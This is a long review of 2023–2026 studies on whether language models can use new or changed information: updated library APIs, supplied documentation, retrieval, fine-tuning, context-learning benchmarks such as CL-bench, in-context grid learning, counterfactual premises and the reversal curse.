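| Qwen3.5 397B | 26.7 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 21.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.0 | 48.3 | 41.7 | 90.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

Ordinary compiler messages roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.8's success rate and nearly tripled Gemini 3.5 Flash's. The models could fix most of their programs once they knew what was wrong. Early feedback helped GLM 5.2 a lot and most of the other models a little.

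Some of these repairs have nothing to do with a changed interface, because Rust's strict rules make it easy to write code that doesn't compile. In the paper's example, Opus 4.8 stored a reference to a temporary value that Rust was about to delete, a memory mistake that could happen with any version of the library. Type mismatches were the most common error reported during generation (37.4%) and can have either cause. Wrong numbers of arguments (18.1%) are better explained by a changed interface. The paper doesn't compare these results with the same projects under the old interface. In a separate task, translating C programs into Rust, 51.8% of Opus 4.8's files failed to compile without feedback, almost the same share as on UpdatedAPI. The researchers chose especially difficult translations, so the two tasks aren't equally hard, but the result shows that failure rates can be this high without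 a changed interface.

### When the prompt describes the change

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, told models about library changes in the prompt. They collected 270 updates to Python libraries from versions released after December 2023. A typical update is that SciPy has removed its `histogram` function and programmers should use NumPy's instead. They asked eleven models, without tools, to write an example of the updated usage. The models were small or fairly old (versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, and GPT-4o-mini).

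With only a short description of the change, the models at least partly adopted it in 74.64% of their answers on average. The code ran in 42.55% of those answers, or about a third of all answers. Adding the full documentation raised the 42.55% to 66.36%, so many of the failures came from missing detail, such as a function's arguments, which a one-sentence description may not list.

Ashik and colleagues attribute the failures partly to outdated patterns that persist despite the new information, but their breakdown of the errors gives this limited support. Among answers that didn't adopt the change, 16.4% used the old function, while 42.1% left out the required one. Among answers that adopted the change but didn't run, the errors included wrong arguments (26.6%) and behaviour the function doesn't have (16%). Of the 270 updates, 97 introduced new functions, which often have no old form for a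 model to reuse. The models sometimes kept to old usage, but more often they applied the new information badly.

### Would a programmer do better?

The main objection to all these tests, as in the clip example, is that a programmer without the documentation would fail too. Misra and colleagues didn't test any programmers, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 50%. The objection holds for GitChameleon's plain scores and the UpdatedAPI results without feedback. Those scores show that models' knowledge goes out of date, which the models' developers already knew.

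Some failures remain even when the model has the information, but these are fewer and harder to interpret. With early feedback, every program that Opus 4.8 wrote for UpdatedAPI compiled, but 13.3% still failed their tests. Those programs no longer called missing functions or passed the wrong types of argument, so the remaining failures came from either ordinary bugs or changes in library behaviour that a compiler can't detect. The clearest failures to use supplied documentation come from the models in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, which were weak by 2026 standards.

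The objection also assumes that the programmer can't look anything up. Someone who has to use an unfamiliar version will usually open its documentation, and the coding assistants in GitChameleon could have done the same. A model that doesn't look up information its tools can reach has failed to adapt, even if it would have reasoned well from what it found. The assistants' scores suggest that such failures happen, but Misra and colleagues don't report how often the assistants searched or what they found.

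Cipollone and colleagues explain that a model might not search because it does so only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge, and an old call that still runs gives no sign of one. The Rust results don't address this problem, because the compiler reported the mistakes in that case. It couldn't do so for swapped arguments of the same type, like those of clip.

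## New library functions with the documentation supplied

A model that misuses a changed library without documentation may simply lack the facts. Researchers can rule this out by putting the facts in the prompt, but they have to choose which. Documentation can be a list of arguments, a worked example, an explanation in prose or the source code, and a programmer learns something different from each. In *NOVELAPIBENCH*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) supplied these kinds of documentation separately and in combination to see which helped.

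### How NovelAPIBench finds what a model doesn't know

For each of 21 Python libraries, the researchers took the last version released by 1 December 2023 and the newest one. A program compared the functions in the two versions and picked out those that were new or whose arguments had changed, which gave 2,600 candidates. The researchers then used automatic tools and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to collect four kinds of information about each function:

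- its signature, meaning its full name and its arguments, with their types, default values and a short explanation of each
- up to three short examples of the function in use
- a description of what it does and how it works, typically about 300 words long
- its source code.

GPT-5-mini also wrote tasks that need the function. Each is a short program with a gap and a request that doesn't name the function. In one task, the program has to build a filter that removes high frequencies from sound, and earlier lines already set the filter's cutoff, width and size. Leaving out the long module name, the missing call is:

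```
kernel = kaiser_sinc_filter1d(
    cutoff=cutoff, half_width=half_width,
    kernel_size=kernel_size)
```

The benchmark keeps a task for a given model only if the model fails it three times without the documentation, so scores without it are close to zero by design. GPT-5-mini must also solve the task at least once in three attempts with all the documentation. This requirement removes broken tasks, but also any that are too hard for GPT-5-mini. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from 2024, 1,670 tasks remained, covering 856 functions from 20 libraries.

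To pass, a completed program must run without an error and call the target function. Where possible, the test software also compares the arguments or results of those calls with the ones in a reference solution. It doesn't check the program's final output.

Each failure gets one of six labels: the wrong function (or a hand-written replacement for the right one), a faulty import, invalid Python, wrong arguments, data of the wrong shape or type, or a mistake in the surrounding code. Simple rules assign the obvious labels and GPT-5-mini assigns the rest. On a sample of failures, these labels matched those of human annotators about 84% of the time.

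### The description left out the function's name

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed on a single attempt, without tools, and how often its code contained a call to the target function.

| Information in the prompt | Passed (%) | Code called the function (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Description | 3.2 | 14.0 |
| Name only | 20.4 | 55.7 |
| Signature | 43.0 | 72.9 |
| Signature and description | 46.9 | 75.3 |
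| Source code | 50.0 | 80.2 |
| Examples | 67.2 | 88.2 |
| Signature and examples | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Everything | 71.4 | 89.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that showing a model how to use a function guides it better than describing what the function does. The 3.2% score for descriptions is poor evidence for this, because those prompts left out the function's name, which the other conditions supplied. A program can't pass without calling the function, so the model usually had to guess a name such as `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`. The low score therefore mostly reflects missing information, as in the clip example without documentation.

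A fairer test compares the model's score with the signature alone to its score with both the signature and the description. Adding the description raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score by 3.9 points, from 43.0% to 46.9%. On the tasks shared by three sizes of the model, it added 3.3 points for the 7B version and only 0.3 for the 32B version. The descriptions may have helped so little because the signature already explained each argument.

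The advantage of examples over signatures can't come from the function's name, because both include it. Some of it may come from how the researchers built the test, since GPT-5-mini wrote the examples and then used them to write the tasks. In 85.3% of the tasks, the reference solution's call used the same argument names as one of the examples. Liu and colleagues therefore generated new examples that weren't used to write the tasks. On the 1,617 tasks for which this worked, the score with examples alone fell from 67.8% to 61.0%, which was still higher than the 44.5% with the signature alone.

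### When an existing function changes

Examples weren't always better than signatures. These are the same model's scores for new functions and for existing functions whose arguments had changed:

| Information in the prompt | New functions (1,376 tasks) | Changed functions (294 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 39.6 | 58.8 |
| Examples | 68.5 | 61.2 |
| Signature and examples | 69.1 | 71.4 |
| Everything | 70.6 | 74.8 |

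Adding the signature to the examples raised scores by less than one point for new functions and about ten for changed ones. One changed function calculates numbers that encode positions in an image. The old version took two arguments, `embed_dim` and `grid`. The new one also takes `output_type`, which sets whether the result is in NumPy's format (the default) or PyTorch's. An example that omits `output_type` looks just like the old usage and doesn't show the change, but the signature always lists the new argument.

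With a new function, the model has no old usage to correct. It needs information about what a whole call looks like, which one example often provides. The contrast with changed functions was sharper with the fresh examples. For changed functions, the model scored 8 points lower with these examples than with the signature, and adding the signature to the examples raised the score by 15 points.

With everything in the prompt, five of the six models that Liu and colleagues tested scored slightly higher on changed functions than on new ones, even though old habits should cause the most trouble with changed functions. By contrast, in the programs where plus meant minus, most models did far worse with swapped meanings than with unfamiliar symbols. The two groups of library tasks aren't matched for difficulty, so comparing them can't show that old habits do no harm. But the conflict is also much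 milder than in those programs, because most of what a model knew about a function is still true after the function gains an optional argument.

### When a search program supplies the documentation

In ordinary use, nobody picks out the right page for the model. Liu and colleagues next had a program search the documentation of all the candidate functions in the same field and choose the five passages that best matched each task. When the search pool included all four kinds of information, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell from 71.4% to 51.0%.

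The search found at least one passage about the right function in 77.4% of the tasks. When it found none, the model passed 1.9% of the time. When it found one or more, the model passed 65.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% on the same tasks when it received the documentation directly. Weighted by the number of tasks, failed searches account for about 13 of the 20 percentage points lost, and successful ones for about 7.

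The model could still lose points after a successful search. The software cuts long documents into passages of up to 512 words, so the model may have received only part of what it needed. The other passages it received may also have made its answer worse.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, found strong evidence of distraction in other small models. They added retrieved documentation for numba-cuda, a library for programming graphics processors, to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises that need no outside library. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell from 85.4% to 59.0%. One exercise is to check whether the keys of a dictionary are all in upper case or all in lower case. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a program that tried to send the keys to a graphics processor, and the program failed every test. The documentation didn't change the correct answer, so this is fragility, caused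 by the same kind of text that is supposed to help a model adapt.

### Several unfamiliar functions at once

Each NovelAPIBench task is about one function, but real programs often combine several. Zhang and colleagues studied such programs because companies write private libraries that never appear in public training data. To stand in for private libraries, they used numba-cuda and ndonnx, a library for working with arrays of numbers. Both first came out in 2024, and the versions tested date from December 2025 or later. Programmers wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda, with tests that check what the code does. An ndonnx task needs 4.6 of the library's functions on average, and a numba-cuda task needs 6.7.

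In one condition, the prompt contained the signature and description of every function the task required. The table shows the percentage of attempts without tools that passed.

| Model (2023–2024) | ndonnx, no documentation | ndonnx, with documentation | numba-cuda, no documentation | numba-cuda, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 30.4 | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.4 | 38.1 | 10.6 | 18.0 |
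| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.4 | 52.6 | 16.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.0 | 48.6 | 35.9 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2 | 37.9 | 30.0 | 39.0 |

Some of the passes without documentation came from models that wrote standalone code and avoided the library.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is using the information, since the models had been given it. In the code they analyzed from the three small models, documentation cut the share of calls to nonexistent ndonnx functions from 26.3% to 1.6%, so the models did take in which functions the library has. But they used only 46.9% of the functions each task required, and 52.6% on numba-cuda. The most common problem was apparently leaving out a necessary step, ahead of calling a function wrongly.

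Zhang and colleagues' prompts contained no examples, though. In NovelAPIBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 46.9% of the tasks when given signatures and descriptions, and 69.5% when given signatures and examples. The models in the table might also have done considerably better with examples, so their scores may understate what they can do with documentation.

The paper describes two failures in detail, both by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. In one, the model had to divide one array by another and put a fallback value wherever the divisor was zero. The documentation in the prompt included `where(cond, a, b)`, which takes values from `a` where the condition is true and from `b` elsewhere. The model wrote:

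```
zero_denominator = ndonnx.where(y == 0)
quotient = ndonnx.where(zero_denominator, fallback, quotient)
```

The first line crashes because it supplies one argument instead of three. Zhang and colleagues say that the model misread the signature, but the second line follows the signature correctly. NumPy, which the model had certainly seen in training, also has a function called `where`, which accepts a condition on its own. The model seems to have followed NumPy's usage in the first line. If so, even a library the model has never seen can conflict with what it learned in training, because developers reuse familiar names.

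The other failure is less clear. The task was to multiply every element of "an array" by a number. The model passed its input straight to `ndonnx.multiply`, which needs at least one array in ndonnx's own format, but the test supplied another kind. The documentation stated this requirement and included the function for converting an array. But the task didn't say which kind of array to expect, and a programmer might also have assumed it would be in ndonnx's format.

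### Training on other functions

Practice might help models that have trouble using documentation. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tasks for some of the functions and tested it on 348 tasks for 178 other functions. They trained one version on solved tasks alone and another with documentation in the prompt. That documentation always covered two unrelated functions and usually the right one too, so that the model could learn to pick out what mattered. They also tried three knowledge-editing methods, which are meant to insert particular facts into a model without changing much else.

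| Version of the model | Passed without documentation (%) | Passed with full documentation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuned on solved tasks | 2.3 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuned with documentation (RAFT) | 1.7 | 85.3 |
| Edited with GRACE | 0.3 | 70.1 |
| Edited with MEMIT | 1.7 | 72.1 |
| Edited with a variant of AlphaEdit | 1.1 | 75.6 |

Fine-tuning improved performance by 11 to 14 points when the documentation was supplied and hardly at all when it wasn't. This would be expected if the model had learned a general skill, since training on one set of functions can't teach it the names of another. None of the editing methods made a significant difference with documentation, which is unsurprising because they inserted facts about other functions.

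Some of the skill gained from fine-tuning was specific to the test. The original model wrote its own replacement for the target function in 24 of the 348 tasks, which counts as a failure even if the replacement works. After either kind of fine-tuning, it did so only once. Of the 57 failures fixed by training on solved tasks, 23 involved the wrong function or none. But 16 involved mistakes in the surrounding code, so the model had learned more than to call whatever function the prompt described. The two fine-tuned versions also failed 17 and 20 tasks, respectively, that the original had solved.

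Training on the target function itself was a poor substitute for documentation. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on two tasks for each function and tested it on a third. With the usual amount of training, it passed 1.9% of the new tasks without documentation. With much longer training, it passed 97.4% of the tasks it had trained on but only 19.5% of the new ones. The original model passed 65.6% of those new tasks when given the documentation.

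Zhang and colleagues had more success by training on far more material about one library. They had each model write thousands of practice tasks from the library's documentation and kept the ones that passed automatic checks. After training on about 20,000 such tasks for ndonnx, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 48.0% of the benchmark without documentation, up from 23.4%. With documentation, the untrained model passed 52.6% and the trained model 56.4%. On numba-cuda, training alone beat documentation alone by more than ten points. Reading therefore doesn't always beat training, but both studies found that a model did best when it had practised and could also read the documentation.

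### GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8

Most of these models are small or old. Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, included two much stronger ones, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in tests on UnseenSDK-Bench. This benchmark covers 12 Python libraries, with tasks that range from a single call to a complete program.

All 12 libraries came out before the training cutoff of Qwen3-32B, the main model in the study, so Kadam defines "unseen" by what a model can recall. He gives the model 200 prompts per library of the form "In Daft, the method that filters rows is called ____" and counts the library as unseen if the model completes fewer than 25% correctly. Qwen3-32B averaged 10.5% on the 12 libraries, compared with 91.5% on NumPy. By the same test, GPT 5.5 had seen nine of the libraries and Claude Opus 4.8 had seen ten. Only Surya, a computer vision library, and Tracecat, a security library,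 were unseen to both.

The two models received the ten passages of the library's source code that a search program ranked as most relevant. They couldn't run code or look anything up. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed tests automatically generated from the library's type declarations, and the percentage that passed a stricter comparison with a reference solution's output.

| Library | Scoring | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-32B trained on the library |
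|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surya | Generated tests | 55.3 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| Surya | Reference output | 45.3 | 44.7 | 56.2 |
| Tracecat | Generated tests | 38.4 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| Tracecat | Reference output | 31.8 | 30.2 | 37.8 |

The last column shows Kadam's own method. He trained Qwen3-32B on each library by reinforcement learning, with practice tasks and tests generated from the source code, and tested it without any retrieved passages. It did better than both larger models, and training took 636 hours of processor time per library. Without this training or any help in the prompt, the same model scored 34.8% on Surya and 11.6% on Tracecat.

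These results show that strong models from 2026 can still fail about half the time on a largely unfamiliar library, but not that the models failed to use information they had. Liu and colleagues' search program missed the right function in almost a quarter of tasks, and Kadam's may have missed passages too. In NovelAPIBench, source code was less useful than examples. Claude Opus 4.8 also had no error messages to learn from, although such messages had helped it greatly in the Rust experiments.

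The recall test is also a rough guide to what a model knows. GPT 5.5 named 22.5% of Tracecat's functions and classes, so Tracecat counts as unseen, but three more percentage points would have made it "seen". A model can also remember a function's name without knowing its arguments. Kadam doesn't report how the two models did on the libraries they had seen, so we can't compare these scores with their scores on familiar libraries. Tracecat may simply be hard, since even the model trained on it did worse there than on all but one of the other libraries.

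### The failures that remain

The best evidence about models that have the right documentation is still NovelAPIBench. With everything in the prompt, the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed 100 of the 348 tasks in the fine-tuning experiment. These were the causes:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Mistake in the surrounding code | 37 |
| Wrong function, or none | 33 |
| Faulty import | 13 |
| Wrong arguments | 12 |
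| Invalid Python | 4 |
| Data of the wrong shape or type | 1 |

Errors in imports, arguments and data formats are the clearest failures to follow the documentation, and together they affected 26 tasks, or about 7%. In one such error from the full benchmark, the model gave SciPy's `black_tophat` an `axis` argument, which the function doesn't have. Many NumPy and SciPy functions have one, so this may be another old habit. But the labels don't separate habits from other mistakes, and even for changed functions they don't show how many wrong calls used the old form.

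The failures to call the right function are harder to interpret. The prompt supplied documentation but didn't order the model to use it, and a model that writes its own working replacement has arguably solved the problem. Larger models did this less often. The rate was 7.2% for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.4% for the 14B version and 1.0% for the 32B version. With full documentation, the 14B and 32B versions scored 84.2% and 84.8% overall. The 7B version passed 86.0% of tasks at least once in five attempts, so many of its failures were on tasks it could sometimes do.

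Mistakes in the surrounding code are the largest group. Some involve the documentation, as when a model called a pandas function correctly but used its result in a way that pandas doesn't allow. Others may be ordinary programming errors. With full documentation, the 7B model passed 86.0% of the easy tasks, 66.9% of the medium ones and 44.4% of the hard ones. The harder tasks mainly require the model to write more code around the call. The gap it has to fill is typically 3 lines in the easy tasks and 15 in the hard ones.

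Researchers would need matching tasks built around functions the model already knows to measure how much of that decline comes from novelty. Wu and colleagues had such a comparison because they tested addition in both base 10 and base 9. NovelAPIBench has none because it discards every task the model can solve without help. A model that passes 44.4% of long tasks with a new function and its documentation might not do much better with a familiar function.

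## Invented facts and rules, read in the prompt or trained into the model

Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University released CL-bench in February 2026 to test whether models can learn a large body of new information from a prompt. One prompt might contain the laws and past cases of a country that doesn't exist, and the model has to decide a new case under them. The benchmark has 500 such collections, called contexts, with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 grading criteria. The average prompt has about 10,400 tokens and the longest has 65,000.

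Specialists spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented some of the material, altered real material such as historical events or mathematical definitions, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. The benchmark therefore mixes information that is merely new with information that conflicts with what models have learned. Dou and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two.

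For six of the ten models, the table gives the percentage of tasks each solved, averaged over three runs. All ten models reasoned at length before answering and worked from the prompt alone.

| Model (2025) | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Systems of rules | Procedures | Data and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
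| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| o3 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

The average for all ten was 17.2%. More reasoning helped GPT-5.1 only a little, raising its score from 21.2% at the low setting to 23.7% at the high one. Dou and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last column to induction, because a model has to find a law in the data instead of applying one stated in the prompt. But those contexts are also the longest, and every model did worse on longer prompts. Most models solved roughly 25–35% of tasks when the context had fewer than 4,000 tokens and 5–10% when it had more than 32,000.

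### A correct answer that failed

One of the tasks in that last column gives the positions of an electron at successive moments as it moves along a helix in a magnetic field. The model has to find the angle at which the electron entered the field. These are the first two rows, rounded:

| t | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.43 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.49 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.17 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ |

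Since z grows steadily with time while x and y go back and forth, the field must point along z. If the units are seconds and metres, dividing each change in position by the elapsed time gives speeds of 8.91 million metres per second along the field, and 4.54 million and 0.06 million across it. The two speeds across the field combine to √(4.54² + 0.06²), or about 4.54 million. The angle between the velocity and the field is therefore arctan(4.54 / 8.91), or 27.0°.

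GPT-5.2 gave exactly this answer and failed the task because it assumed that the field points along z without explaining why and didn't state the units of the positions. The first complaint is fair, because the instructions at the top of the prompt required a brief justification of every result. The second is harder to defend, since the table gives no units.

The task also needs very little new knowledge, because the formula is in physics textbooks and only the measurements are new. To check that models couldn't answer from memory, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 tasks, and GPT-5.1 then solved 0.9% of them. This shows that the tasks depend on their contexts, but not that everything in the contexts is new. For example, even someone who already knew the formula couldn't calculate this electron's angle without the table.

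Another task, closer to the tests with unfamiliar libraries, provides documentation for invented software that controls delivery drones. A user wants drone D-998 to take hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demands a function called `force_launch_override()` to skip the safety checks. The documentation has no such function, but it does include `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the operator must call before a legal flight. The instructions require the model to refuse unsafe requests and offer a permitted alternative. Gemini 3 Pro refused the override, but its alternative left out the airspace request and didn't fill in the drone or the destination. It met two of the four criteria. Its answer and GPT-5.2's both score zero, although Gemini's failure is much more serious because anyone who followed its answer would have launched without clearance.

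### What the models missed

A CL-bench task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. The research organization Epoch AI also uses the percentage of tasks solved this way as the headline figure on its *CL-bench* results page. A model that met each of 17 criteria 95% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only 42% of the tasks. Low scores therefore don't mean that models learned almost nothing from the contexts.

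GPT-5.1 graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 graded answers judged a similar share to be graded correctly. If those rates apply to whole answers, grading errors could still matter when the best model solves fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Dou and colleagues didn't test people on the tasks. The specialists who wrote the material already knew the answers, and other people might lack the background to follow it.

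In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues examined which criteria models fail. They distinguished the content of an answer from local specifications, which are the context's own rules about what a valid answer must include or look like. In their example, a model reads 40,000 tokens of documentation and has to log anomalies in a stream of events. The documentation requires the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning` when an event number is missing. A model that notices the gap but describes it in other words fails, even though the content of its answer is right.

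GPT-5.1 and a rule-based program each sorted the criteria, and the researchers kept a label only where the two agreed. They classified 55.4% of the criteria as local specifications and 22.6% as content, and left the rest as ambiguous. A model could infer only 23.3% of the specifications from the user's request. But 95.5% were traceable to the context, mostly to an explicit statement. The researchers judged 0.4% impossible to derive from the context and couldn't judge the remaining 4.1%. So a careful reader of the context could have found nearly all the requirements that the graders enforced.

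These specifications seem to cause so many failures because there are so many of them, rather than because models miss them unusually often. The weighted average of the pass rates that Zhong and colleagues give for eight kinds of specification is about 77%, slightly above the 76% that GPT-5.1 achieved on all criteria. Their conclusion that finding these specifications is a key bottleneck therefore seems stronger than their results support.

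They also describe most failures as near-misses, but by their own figures many were substantial. GPT-5.1 at its medium setting solved 22.55% of the tasks. Only 281 of its failed answers, about one in five, missed just one criterion, and the average failed answer met about 64% of its criteria.

The researchers then had the model list the context's requirements before answering, check its draft against the list and repair it. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14%, the highest they report, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%. None of twelve other methods, including better search within the context and various ways of checking answers, raised GPT-5.1's score by as much as one point. The model received sample lists from other tasks of this type, which may have taught it what graders tend to look for. But it had to draw each new list from the new context, and the lists covered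 94.4% of the specification criteria.

Models did no better with less formal material. *CL-bench Life*, a benchmark from April 2026, has 405 tasks based on group chats, personal archives and records of everyday behaviour. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of them, and the average was 13.8%. The benchmark also grades answers against about 13 criteria per task.

### A map of words

CL-bench shows whether a model's answer was right, but not what happened inside the model. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, looked inside models that had to learn an invented structure from the prompt. Here is a smaller version of that structure:

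```
lamp    river   coat
piano   apple   stone
cloud   fork    train
```

The model is given only a long random walk over this grid, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before: lamp, river, apple, piano, cloud, fork, train, stone, coat and so on. The words are unrelated in ordinary English, so a model can learn that "lamp" is next to "piano" only from the prompt. The real experiments used grids of 16 or 25 words. They also used lines of words, for which the prompt listed neighbouring pairs instead of a walk.

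As a model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer and depends on the preceding words. Earlier research had found that after a long enough walk, these lists come to mirror the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this with two measures. If hᵢ is the list for word i, the first measure is

(sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring words) / (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs).

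A falling value means that neighbours are moving closer together relative to other words. The second measure is the correlation between how far apart two words' lists are and how many steps apart the words are on the grid. As the walk got longer, the first measure generally fell and the second rose in Google's Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion weights) and in OLMo 2 (13 billion).

The researchers next tested whether the models could use this structure. In one experiment, the model had to continue the walk with any valid neighbour. The models did this reliably when the walk was in a reply that the researchers had started on their behalf, which they could continue directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The two measures were about equally good in both cases, so the models had formed the same internal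 map but often couldn't act on it after a short interruption.

In the other experiment, the models had to use the grid in a new way. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and the models had to apply it to another word. In the small grid above, "lamp" becomes "cloud" and "river" becomes "fork", so "coat" should become "train". "Coat" and "train" are never next to each other in the walk, so the model has to work out where they are on the grid.

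The open models did badly. One of their better results, an accuracy of about 40% on the 16-word grid, is close to what guessing could achieve. For the two-step rule, the six examples in the prompt use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses a thirteenth, so a model that picked at random from the remaining three would be right a third of the time. For the one-step rule, a model that picked a random neighbour would also be right a third of the time.

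When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75% on the same grid. They could learn the rule from the examples, so most of the trouble was in getting from the walk to the grid. The internal lists help explain why, since they reflected the grid less clearly when the words reappeared in the examples than they had during the walk. Longer walks didn't solve the problem, and neither did showing the models complete solved examples first.

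Lepori and colleagues call the internal maps "largely inert", meaning that researchers can detect them but the model doesn't use them in the later task. The finding is also a reason to be cautious about the measures. If each word's list merely absorbed something from the words around it, neighbouring words would have similar lists, and a map would appear even though the model had nothing it could use.

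Reasoning models can write down what they have worked out, so they don't depend on those internal lists in the same way. Lepori and colleagues tested four from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. These models were often considerably better than the open ones on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models reached the maximum when the prompt included the coordinates, so they had no trouble with the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, which counted as correct even if they had put the words in the wrong places. Telling the models the size of the grid in the main task helped, but they still made mistakes.

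Reconstructing a 25-word grid from 1,500 steps is also a hard puzzle. Lepori and colleagues didn't report human scores, and many people would want to draw the grid on paper. Limiting its written reasoning often made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better without any.

### If Paris were in Italy

In the tests so far, the prompt contained nearly everything the model needed. Many real questions combine something new with something the model already knows. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside its stored knowledge that Paris is in France but still use its knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

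The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, apparently without tools, on yes-or-no questions about causes, so guessing would score 50%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with explanations. The figures here are approximate because the paper shows the results as charts.

| Information in the prompt | Example | Without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with what the model knows | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
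| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | 90% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 | Higher than before |

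This is the same order as in the programs with altered operators, where most models did worse with contradictory meanings than with unfamiliar ones. But it is strange that GPT-5 did no better than chance when Gemini 2.5 Pro could treat a plus sign as subtraction throughout an entire program. The questions may be part of the reason. Like the false rule for counting divisors, "heavy rain makes deserts expand" contradicts a fact instead of changing a convention, and it isn't obvious how much else would change if it were true. Cacti would have more desert to grow in, but they would also get more rain, which they tolerate badly, so a sensible person could answer no.

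Yamin and colleagues suggest another reason. After the initial training, developers usually train a model further to be truthful, which may discourage it from accepting false premises. To exclude that influence, the researchers trained small networks from scratch on invented facts until the networks could combine two stored facts into a conclusion they hadn't seen. They then fine-tuned the networks on questions that supplied a premise, which changed the first fact, changed the second, or had no bearing on the answer.

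They report that fine-tuning of this kind often brings only small gains and can damage what a model already knew. The likely danger is that the model learns a shortcut, such as repeating whatever country the premise mentions. It would then get the Paris question right without using what it knows about the Eiffel Tower. But if the prompt supposes that New York is in Canada and asks where the Eiffel Tower would stand, the model will answer "Canada", when the answer is still France. Training a model to stop ignoring premises can thus make it apply them where they are irrelevant, much as the image classifiers became less sensitive to changes that mattered.

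The side effects differed between models. On questions with an irrelevant premise, fine-tuning improved GPT-4o's accuracy but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Yamin and colleagues think the difference in size may explain this, but two models aren't enough to show it.

### "A is B", then "who is B?"

Developers can also put new facts into a model by training it on them. Suppose they fine-tune a model on an invented sentence of the form "A is B":

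> Orla Venn is the composer of *Salt Lanterns*.

They then ask two questions:

> Who is Orla Venn?
>
> Who is the composer of *Salt Lanterns*?

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts of the form "A is B". The models could often give B when asked about A, but when they were given B and asked for A, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. A person who knows the fact can answer both questions. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when asked about her.

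This is less surprising given how models learn. Training on the sentence about Orla Venn makes *Salt Lanterns* more probable after her name. It doesn't directly make her name more probable after *Salt Lanterns*, because the two never appear in that order in the text. Sentences about celebrities rarely name their parents first, so the same explanation may apply to GPT-4.

These models, all from 2023 or earlier, didn't learn "B is A" from training on "A is B", but they could usually infer it when "A is B" was in the prompt. The reversal curse is therefore not evidence that they couldn't understand the implication.

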